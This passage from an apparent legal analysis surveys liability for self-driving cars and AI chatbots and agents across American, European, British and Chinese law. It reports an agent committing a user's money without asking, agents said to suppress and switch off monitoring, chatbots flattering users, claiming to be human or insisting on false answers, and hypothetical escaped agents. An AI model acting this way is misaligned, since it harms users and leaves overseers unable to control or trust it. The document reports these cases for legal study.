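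Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

Business groups have argued for a pro-innovation default in the Tesla case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other industry groups joined, objects that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding three more: a block on using Autopilot outside suitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and braking for obstacles outside the lane. The brief argues that none of these was industry custom in 2019, and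 that carmakers will drop useful features if each one creates a duty to add others. It also points out that braking for objects beside the road can cause false stops and rear-end collisions.

The point about false stops is a good one, and a jury would weigh it when comparing designs under Florida law. The point about custom is weaker. In 2017 Cadillac began selling a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes, so two of the three features were already on sale. Custom is also a poor guide when an industry is only a few years old and Tesla helped set its customs.

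Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the states argue that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. If the court does not overturn the verdict, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would cut the total from $243 million to about $170 million. Florida has taken a much more cautious position in its own suit against OpenAI. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems like Autopilot died in committee in March, but its sponsor can file it again.

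The verdict has not led to more trials. In June 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). In September it settled with the family of a driver who died when his Model S, on Autopilot, hit a parked fire engine. The judge in that case had found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading, but the case settled before a jury could decide whether it was (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

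### When nobody is driving

No American court appears to have ruled in 2026 on who pays when a car with no human driver crashes. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) reports a September ruling about the company's charging sites, in which a California court lifted an order that had stopped them from operating overnight. The city's nuisance case continues.

Contracts will keep many of these claims out of court. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, a guide for claimants' lawyers, explains that Waymo's account holders agree to private arbitration, and that the terms are written to bind their guests too. Pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars can still sue if they have no account, so any precedents will probably come from their cases. Cowan advises pleading both negligence and product defect, but concentrating on what the company did,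 such as how it supervised its remote assistants or responded to earlier incidents, because a software defect is harder to prove. InstaLaw's *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025), filed against Waymo in San Francisco for Jenifer Hanki, pleads both negligence and strict product liability. A court that hears such a case may never have to decide whether the horse analogy applies to a taxi. But if the company was careful and the cyclist in the cape cannot prove a defect, the cyclist will recover nothing unless a judge adopts something like the employee analogy.

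### Germany, Britain and the American states

Under German law, the cyclist would recover damages without a court having to draw any analogy. The 1909 rule still makes the keeper of a car, usually the owner, strictly liable for injuries from its operation unless an external event beyond anyone's control caused them. A software error does not count as such an event. The cyclist would claim from the keeper's compulsory insurer, which may then claim against the manufacturer.

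Germany therefore had no compensation gap to close, and its legislature could deal with other questions. In 2017 it allowed drivers of highly automated cars to turn their attention away if they stay ready to take over, required the cars to record who was in control, and doubled the cap on the keeper's strict liability to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident. A 2021 act admitted cars without drivers in approved areas, under a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the car off remotely. It also removed such cars from the old strict liability exemption for vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, which the Bundestag had failed to abolish in the 1970s. Without that change, victims of slow driverless shuttles would have had to prove fault.

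Britain passed laws on self-driving cars before any were in use on its roads. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who need not show that the car was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each car that the government authorises as self-driving must have a company responsible for how it drives, and that company faces fines or loss of authorisation if the car drives unsafely. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which resembles the employee analogy. It planned to have the scheme fully running in the second half of 2027. The 2018 Act does not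 define when a car has "caused" an accident, so courts will have to decide, for example, whether an insurer owes anything to a cyclist who swerves into a self-driving taxi that had no time to stop.

| | Who pays the injured cyclist | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The keeper's insurer, under strict liability up to a cap | That the car's operation injured her |
| Great Britain | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself |
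| Most American states | The company, if she wins | Carelessness or a defect |

The United States has no federal statute that settles the cyclist's question. The House of Representatives passed a bill on automated vehicles in 2017, but the Senate did not. Many states passed laws, mostly on testing and traffic rules. Florida treats an engaged automated driving system as the car's operator, and in 2017 Texas made the system's owner the operator for traffic law. When Herzberg died, American law had settled where companies could test but not who should pay if a test went wrong. *Waymo Robotaxis in Los Angeles* (Sweat, 2026) reports that California closed its gap over traffic tickets only in July 2026, when a law took effect that lets police cite the manufacturer. Sweat, an injury lawyer, expects these citations to serve as evidence of fault.

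### Making the manufacturer pay for everything

The best-known American proposal, made by Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin in a 2019 article, would require manufacturers of highly automated vehicles to pay for every bodily injury that arises from the vehicles' operation, regardless of fault. The rule would take effect once such vehicles make up a quarter of all registered vehicles. Victims would give up the right to sue and accept limits on payments for pain and suffering. Workers' compensation makes a similar trade for a similar reason. When software drives, investigating each crash for a defect is slow and expensive, while the manufacturer can correct an error across the whole fleet.

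Under the proposal, early victims, like the cyclist in the cape, would have to rely on ordinary law for years. Legal disputes would also shift to other questions, such as whether an injury "arises from" a taxi that a drunk driver rammed.

The law professor Ryan Calo argued in 2018 that existing law could handle driverless cars, with the large exception of harm that nobody could foresee. He imagined a hybrid car that learns it runs more efficiently on a full battery, starts its petrol engine overnight in a closed garage to charge the battery, and kills the family with exhaust fumes. The maker may not be liable for negligence, but the relatives would probably receive compensation under a rule that ignores foreseeability, like the one Abraham and Rabin propose.

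### Whom people blame

Where liability still depends on fault, jurors have to divide it, and studies conflict on how they might do so. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described crashes to participants in which a human and an automated system shared control and a pedestrian died. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would blame faulty cars too little, and concluded that regulators might have to set the standards instead. A later study by Peng Liu and Manqing Du found the opposite, with participants blaming the automation more than the human it was working with.

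The Benavides jury put two-thirds of the blame on McGee, as Awad's study would predict, but awarded punitive damages only against Tesla. The jurors had heard weeks of evidence about what Tesla knew, while participants in such studies read a short description, which helps explain the punitive award. In states like Florida, a defendant's share of the blame determines how much it pays in compensatory damages. If the jury had put 10% of the blame on Tesla, its compensatory bill would have fallen from $43 million to $13 million. A company can therefore save money by making sure that a human is always nominally in charge.

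### What accident data made possible

Legislators acted decades late on the railways, and after 1996 American judges applied a single statute to an internet that kept changing. Courts and legislatures have dealt with automated cars at the same time, and both have had good information. Since 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In January 2026 one such report led it to open an investigation into a Waymo that had struck a child near a school, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Such data is useful only to people who can get it, though. Electrek reports that the judge in the Benavides case sanctioned Tesla after an independent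 researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist.

As with automated vehicles, courts are hearing claims about AI while Congress argues over bills. But there are no statistics on AI catastrophes comparable to those on road accidents. American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven. An automated fleet no safer than that average would have about a 5% chance of driving 240 million miles without killing anyone, so a record that long without a death is decent evidence that the fleet is safer. To be equally confident that a new AI model has less than a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, an observer would need about 3,000 comparable models released without one. Developers can report near misses, as California already requires for some serious incidents, but nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each disaster.

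Car accidents are also small enough to insure. Because insurers could cover the losses, Germany and Britain could promise to pay an injured cyclist before settling whether the software was at fault. No insurer could make that promise for a catastrophe, and AI developers have no general duty to insure against one.

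## Whether an AI model is a product, a service or speech

Nobody in the Benavides trial disputed that a Tesla is a product. Courts are less sure about a chatbot, which people use through a website and do not own. The classification matters because strict liability usually applies to products, while negligence applies to services. The First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US constitution, may defeat a claim over protected speech under either rule.

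In 1988 two Americans needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. They sued the publisher, but in *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) a federal appeals court ruled against them. It held that product liability does not cover the ideas and expression in a book, and that a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. However, the judges accepted that aeronautical charts are products, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. They also remarked that software that fails to do its job might be a product.

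Suppose a mushroom hunter sends a photograph to a chatbot, which wrongly tells her the mushroom is safe. If the chatbot is a product, she can argue that its design is defective. In California, once she shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the chatbot is a service, she has to prove that the company was careless. If its answer is protected speech, like the encyclopedia's text, she may lose before anyone examines the design.

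### The argument for each label

The best argument for calling a chatbot a product is the scale of its use. OpenAI said in August 2025 that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to a petition published with the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Users cannot inspect the model, while the company can test it, correct it for everyone and spread the cost of injuries. Judges gave similar reasons in the 1960s when they made manufacturers strictly liable.

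The main objection to treating a chatbot as a product is that its outputs are dynamic, which Google argued in May 2026 when it asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). This is a weak reason to say a chatbot isn't a product, since a car also behaves differently for every driver, and a chatbot has the same training and safeguards for all its users. The objection is stronger when a claimant has to prove that a design flaw caused her harm. Suppose the chatbot misidentifies the mushroom in 10 of 100 attempts. If a safer design would have removed 6 of those errors, it would probably have saved the claimant. If it would have removed only 4, it would probably not have saved her, and she loses even though the company could have made a better chatbot.

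Companies can argue that a chatbot is a service because it runs on their computers and answers on request. They can also point to the American Law Institute's summary of the law, which defines a product as tangible property and excludes services even when firms sell them commercially. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes that courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. Some claimants also prefer the service label. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping someone conduct a lawsuit. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* observes that the complaint treats OpenAI as a professional adviser and mentions that ChatGPT could pass the bar exam.

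However, the law of services developed for situations where a court can examine how a person judged a particular case. A lawyer who gives bad advice can explain why. Nobody at OpenAI considered the mushroom hunter's question, so a court hearing a negligence claim has to examine how the company trained and tested the model, much as it would examine a product's design.

The speech argument rests on the fact that a chatbot produces words and people have a right to receive information. It is the companies' best hope of ending a case as early as AOL ended Zeran's, since nobody knows whether Section 230 covers chatbots. The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that strings of words are indisputably speech. Clay Calvert of AEI, a Washington think tank, warns that denying that chatbot output is speech would deter companies from developing generative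 AI.

The strongest argument against treating a chatbot's output as protected speech is that the First Amendment protects people who communicate ideas, and nobody chose the chatbot's sentences. An encyclopedia's author, by contrast, meant what the entry says. In *Moody v NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly asked whether platform owners make an expressive choice when they let an AI decide which posts are hateful. Companies can answer that they choose their model's character, and that this is more like a playwright's choice than a manufacturer's.

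Even if a chatbot's output is speech, some claims over it can go ahead, including defamation, which has always applied to speech. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over a chatbot that allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault against him (Claims Journal (2026)). By contrast, courts have rarely held publishers liable for careless advice about mushrooms.

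### Garcia v Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app let him talk to invented characters, and he grew attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The characters appeared to type, wrote "Uhm", and often insisted they were real people. He withdrew from his family and left the school basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 he took his own life moments after exchanging messages with the Daenerys character.

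His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true.

Conway accepted that courts do not generally treat ideas or words as products. But she held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims came from defects in it, such as the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems, rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". A federal judge in the social media litigation had already made this distinction in 2023, comparing some of the platforms' functions with tangible property and separating them from ideas and content (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

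Goldman thinks the distinction makes no sense. He argues that designing an app is itself expression, that nobody can describe a chatbot's defect without describing what it does, and that courts may have no power to order some of the repairs, such as age checks. The last argument lost some force in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites. The second argument is harder to answer, because the mushroom hunter's complaint is that the chatbot told her something false. In Sewell's case, the missing age check counts as design but the character's last reply does not, although the reply seems much more closely connected with his death. The distinction may therefore leave claimants with the claims that are easiest to classify but not those that are easiest to link to the harm.

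On speech, Conway allowed the companies to rely on their users' right to receive information, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The companies had compared the app with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but she said they had to explain how the app resembled them. For example, the Supreme Court had found that video games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot.

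Google stayed in the case on two grounds. Garcia alleged that Google engineers had first built the underlying model, and that Google had later supplied computing power tailored to the start-up. Conway held that this could make Google liable as the maker of a component that it had helped to integrate. She also let a claim of aiding and abetting proceed, because internal Google research had allegedly identified the dangers of such a model. Goldman fears that anyone who licenses a model could become strictly liable for other firms' apps, and that developers would respond by refusing to license. Conway's reasoning is narrower, since she relied on Google's close involvement and distinguished a case about a firm that had merely helped design car seats. But under the Florida rule she applied, a supplier is also liable if the component itself is defective, however little it had to do with the finished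 app, so the car seat case would not protect a developer whose model is dangerous in every app.

A default probably did not decide any of this. Two of the three conditions hold, because courts had split on whether virtual platforms are products, and a judge who wanted above all to protect the new industry would have dismissed the claim. The third condition, a general reason, is missing. Conway relied on analogies and on the companies' failure to argue their own analogies properly. At most, she declined to apply a pro-innovation default.

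The companies asked for an immediate appeal. FIRE, a free speech group, supported them in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that first rulings on a new speech technology have a lasting effect. Graham found something similar with early rulings on cars. Conway refused the request in July. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* stresses that the court never reached the merits. No appeals judge reviewed Conway's distinction, and it does not bind other courts.

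### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered twelve Californian suits against OpenAI to be coordinated under one judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a breakdown of the first eight, five of which concern deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases under Judge Ethan Schulman, including one from a family in Lebanon, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

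The petition for coordination describes the alleged defects as features: a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that suggest empathy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user feels, constant encouragement to keep talking, and availability at any hour. The families' lawyers also represented Garcia, and their list stays within the design category in Conway's distinction between an app's design and its expression. Sycophancy is hard to classify under that distinction. It looks like design because training produces it across millions of conversations, but it harms a user only through particular sentences.

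The best-known suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns Adam Raine, who died at 16 in April 2025. His parents claim defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so that they still have a case if the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than a hundred times, and that his death resulted at least partly from his misuse of ChatGPT. It based the misuse argument on its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require minors to have a parent's consent.

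*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", a classification that would take it outside product liability. In the closest Californian ruling, from 2023, a state court held that social media platforms are not products but still let young users sue for negligence. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury hearing one of those negligence claims ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million. If OpenAI wins the same ruling, it won't have to justify its design under California's product test, but it will still face juries in negligence cases.

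In early December 2026 the question was still open in San Francisco. Murphy's order dealt with case management, so it doesn't show a default answer. The next ruling could matter far more than Conway's because Murphy named a single appeals court to review the coordinated cases. A published decision from a California appeals court binds every trial judge in the state, where most leading developers are based.

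State governments have found a way to avoid the question of labels. On 14 October eight states filed largely identical suits against OpenAI. Together with Florida's suit, these put similar claims before nine state courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and a state can prove a false claim under consumer law without having to establish whether ChatGPT is a product.

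### Europe names software as a product

American judges are still arguing about whether an AI model is a product, but the European Union's legislature has answered the question. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It lists software as a product, and its preamble adds that this includes software used through the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A European family suing over a model released in 2027 will therefore be able to skip the argument that Mathias Habib's family in Lebanon had to have in San Francisco over whether ChatGPT is a product.

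The claimant still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the company may rebut this presumption. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the damage.

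A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, although member states may limit that defence. Developers of large models will surely invoke it, but it will be hard to use for any danger that researchers have already described publicly, even if the developer's own tests missed it.

The preamble also states that information is not a product, and that the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. So the dispute over speech arises here too, as a dispute over what counts as information. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the 1985 directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatism to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not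 a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the paper it was printed on.

A European judge with the mushroom hunter's case will have to decide whether to treat a chatbot's answer like the horseradish column or as the behaviour of defective software. The second seems the better reading. The columnist made the mistake and the printing press worked perfectly, whereas a chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom is itself malfunctioning. If the legislature had meant to exclude everything a language model writes, calling AI providers manufacturers would have had very little effect on chatbots. A court could still decide otherwise. A judge who settled the point by appealing to consumer protection or to the needs of European AI firms would be applying a default.

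The directive protects only individuals and mainly covers injury and damaged property, so the retailer that lost millions through an AI application could not use it. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made such losses easier to recover by having courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, seeing no prospect of agreement. Claims over false statements or purely financial losses therefore still fall under each country's own fault rules.

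### A false answer in Hangzhou

China's legislature has not named AI models as products, and a court there took the opposite view from the European Union. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he corrected it, it insisted that it was right, then said it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and he could sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the company there for 9,999 yuan.

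The court dismissed his claim in a judgment that became widely known in January 2026. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a promise, and that the chatbot's statements were not the company's. It classified the chatbot as a service and applied the Civil Code's general fault rule instead of strict product liability. The company had a strict duty to block illegal content, but for ordinary mistakes it only had to warn users clearly and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy, both of which it had done.

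The judges chose fault because, they reasoned, a general chatbot has no single purpose against which to check its quality, wrong information is not usually very dangerous, and providers cannot fully foresee or control what a model writes. They added that strict liability could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry. That last reason is as plain a statement of a pro-innovation default as Judge Earl's sentence about factories in *Losee*, and like Earl's, it may not have changed the result. Liang had not proved that the error caused him any loss, so his claim would probably have failed under strict liability too. Under the three-part test, the default appears in the reasoning but did not decide the case.

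A Georgia judge reached a similar result in 2025 under defamation law. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because it had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. Warnings helped the developers in both cases because the stakes were low and the users could check the information. The Hangzhou judges' assumption that wrong information is seldom dangerous would not hold in the mushroom hunter's case. Chinese judgments do not generally bind later courts, so another judge could treat that case differently.

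### From one death to many

Some of the pending cases involve people who never used the chatbot. One of the first twelve suits in San Francisco was filed for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his paranoia. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a parallel case over the same two deaths (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Another family alleges that Google's Gemini led a man to consider a "mass casualty attack" before he killed himself (Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026)).

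In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Plaintiffs in seven suits claim both that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent, because it had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public (2026)). Calling ChatGPT a service could hurt OpenAI here, because a service provider that reads and flags conversations is easier to compare to a therapist. In *Tarasoff* (1976) California's supreme court held that a therapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A car manufacturer has no such duty to people its customers threaten. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has denied any duty to warn and argued that it could not have known the attacker's plans (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable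 For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

Suppose a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Under Conway's distinction, the victims could sue over a missing safeguard as a design defect, but a claim over the instructions would look like a claim about ideas. The First Amendment might not protect the instructions. In *Rice v Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, and an AI developer is unlikely to do the same.

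OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, that the teenager broke its terms of use, may matter even more. Product law does not ordinarily excuse a maker from misuse it could have foreseen, and the San Francisco court may have to decide whether this breach was foreseeable misuse. Anyone who uses a model to build a weapon also breaks its terms, so if the judge accepts the defence, other developers will rely on the ruling after a far larger disaster, even against victims who never agreed to any terms.

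## Who answers when an AI system acts on its own

In most of the chatbot cases, a person read a model's words before acting. An AI agent can remove that step by planning a task, choosing software tools and carrying out the plan without asking a person at each stage. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay for the sponsorship, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

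Nobody wanted that outcome, since Heyneman had not asked for a sponsorship and the agent's developer had probably never heard of him. If an agent's unplanned decision injured a stranger, a court would have to decide whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, how to trace its cause through an opaque model and a chain of firms, and whether a firm is liable for an AI system's actions as it would be for an employee's.

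Rules that depend on intention will often give no answer. The main US anti-hacking law, for example, lets a victim sue someone who intentionally gets into a computer without permission. If an AI agent breaks in and no human meant it to, whose intention would count is unclear. Claimants will therefore rely mostly on negligence and product liability.

Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself just by saying that the system acted autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

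### How broadly to describe the danger

A developer can be liable without having predicted an agent's exact steps, because courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. Yao accepts that foreseeing a general type of failure is enough to give the developer a duty of care, but thinks it doesn't help a court divide fault between the developer and the user.

Two British cases from the 1960s show how much depends on the way a judge describes a danger. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in, and a freak explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that burns were foreseeable, so it didn't matter that the explosion wasn't. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal held that a splash was foreseeable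 but an eruption was not, so the worker lost.

A judge has the same choice with AI. The judge can describe the harm broadly, as a model with hacking skills getting out of its test environment and damaging someone's computer, or narrowly, as hundreds of agents working together for days to attack one particular company. Developers have discussed the first danger for years, but few people expected the second before 2026. No precedent fixes the right level of detail, so a judge's leaning towards industry or safety can decide the case through the wording alone, without appearing in the judgment.

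Each published incident makes it harder for a developer to describe a disaster so narrowly that it seems unforeseeable. The excuse of unforeseeability is therefore strongest for the first disaster of its kind. A developer who foresaw a disaster but thought it very unlikely has a weaker excuse. In *Wagon Mound (No 2)*, a 1966 appeal from Australia, a ship's engineer had let oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire. The judges held that a reasonable person would have stopped the leak because, although the chance of a fire was tiny, the damage would be great and stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

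### Tracing the harm through several firms

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that scores patients' urgency out of 100 and puts anyone below 50 at the back of the queue. One firm trained the model, a second adapted it for hospitals, and the hospital set it up. A patient with sepsis should score 80, but each of the three made a careless mistake that takes 20 points off. The patient scores 20, waits too long and dies.

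Under the usual test, a defendant is liable only if the patient would have lived without that defendant's mistake. Without any one of the mistakes, the other two would still have brought the score down to 40, so all three defendants escape liability if a court applies the test strictly. No single mistake was enough to cause the death either, because one alone would have left the score at 60.

In its Legal Statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply the rule on material contribution to AI, according to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under this rule, which English courts already use in claims over industrial disease and medical treatment, a claimant may only need to show that a defendant's breach of duty probably contributed materially to the harm. All three defendants in the sepsis case could then be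 liable.

The claimant still has to show that each defendant was careless and that its carelessness affected the score, and nobody can break down a real model's output as neatly as in this example. The Taskforce considers the causation problems that opaque AI creates "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. That may be true of medicine, where doctors often cannot say exactly why a patient died. But medical experts can draw on studies of thousands of similar patients, whereas the firms may have changed the model several times since the accident.

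American courts have sometimes required defendants to explain how an injury happened. In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), a patient in California woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had caused it. The state's supreme court let him proceed against all the doctors and nurses in charge of him, who then had to account for what they had done. A judge could extend this by analogy to the firms behind an AI system, although those firms, unlike the hospital staff, were never physically present with the victim and may know little about each other's work.

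Yao would rely on the agent's log, which records the user's instructions, the tools the agent used and what it did with them. In the Davos case, a log should show that Heyneman authorised meetings and that the agent never asked him before committing the money. This is a sensible way to divide fault between a user and a developer, but the developer usually holds the log, and it may be incomplete. According to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state notes in its complaint that OpenAI itself reported in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Yao includes keeping reliable logs in the standard of care for developers, so a court that adopted this standard could treat a missing log as evidence of carelessness.

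### Why a firm is not its AI system's employer

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, however carefully it chose and trained them. In the Taskforce's view, a firm can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody is vicariously liable for what it does. A firm can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI.

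If a careless nurse overlooks a patient with sepsis, the hospital is vicariously liable. Oddly, if the hospital replaces the nurse with an AI system that it chose and supervised carefully, and the system makes the same mistake, the patient's family cannot recover damages on that basis. The Taskforce fills much of this gap with non-delegable duties, which a person cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. A hospital has such a duty to treat its patients safely, and an employer has one to provide a safe system of work. The Taskforce thinks that whoever owes the duty will probably be liable for harm the AI causes, even if it was not careless to use the AI.

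Non-delegable duties generally arise from an existing relationship, so they protect patients and employees better than strangers. If an escaped agent attacks a company's computers, the company has no such relationship with the agent's developer. A cyclist injured by a driverless taxi has no such relationship with its operator either, and would need Britain's compulsory insurance scheme, because the Taskforce's view rules out treating the AI system like an employee.

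The Taskforce's conclusion follows if the point of vicarious liability is to make someone liable in addition to the wrongdoer. But courts also justify it on the ground that a business that profits from delegated work should bear the risks, which applies equally well to software. Precedent doesn't clearly settle which justification matters when a machine does the work. A court that preferred the first and left the stranger without compensation would arguably be applying a default, and the result would benefit the firms that use AI.

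Yao compares an AI agent that drifts away from its instructions with an employee on a "frolic", the old term for a worker who goes off on business of his own. Employers are not liable for frolics. The victim can still sue the employee, but the victim of an AI agent has nobody to sue unless someone else is liable. Yao therefore combines the comparison with strict product liability, which makes the maker liable. Courts are also unlikely to accept that the system alone is responsible. In 2024 Air Canada suggested that its website's chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about refunds, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

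### Two attempts to state the law in advance

The Taskforce thinks existing law can handle most AI harms. It expects courts to reduce damages when victims are partly to blame, for example if a driver follows an AI-planned route despite knowing it is dangerous. It also warns professionals that they might be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it.

Its approach to defamation is less satisfactory. The Taskforce suggests that a firm is more likely to count as the publisher of an AI system's false statement if someone at the firm reviews the output before publication. A firm could therefore reduce its liability by checking less, the same problem that arose when Prodigy was treated as a publisher because it moderated its bulletin boards. However, the Taskforce also counts deliberately using AI to publish statements to the public as a reason to hold the firm responsible.

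English law is least clear about when developers of general-purpose models are liable. Since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a manufacturer has owed a duty of care to consumers it never meets, but the duty is doubtful if someone could reasonably have examined the product before it reached them. The firm that trained the hospital's model would argue that the other two should have tested it for medical use. That argument is strong if they had the access and skill to find the fault, but weak if training had left a dangerous tendency in the model that no customer could have detected. A distant developer is even less likely to be liable for purely financial losses, such as the retailer's lost sales, because English courts rarely impose a duty to prevent such losses without a close relationship between the parties.

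The statement covers only non-deliberate harms under English private law, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. It therefore leaves out cases where someone uses an AI system to hurt people, which is how many feared catastrophes would begin. It does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive.

American lawyers are attempting something similar more slowly. The American Law Institute's council approved a project on AI liability in October 2024, and two law professors are drafting the text. One of them, Mark Geistfeld, said when the project began that there was not yet enough case law on AI to summarise, so the two are writing principles based on existing tort doctrine. The institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* limits the project to bodily injury and property damage. Geistfeld expects hard questions about opaque decisions, growing autonomy,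 general-purpose systems and how to divide responsibility along the supply chain.

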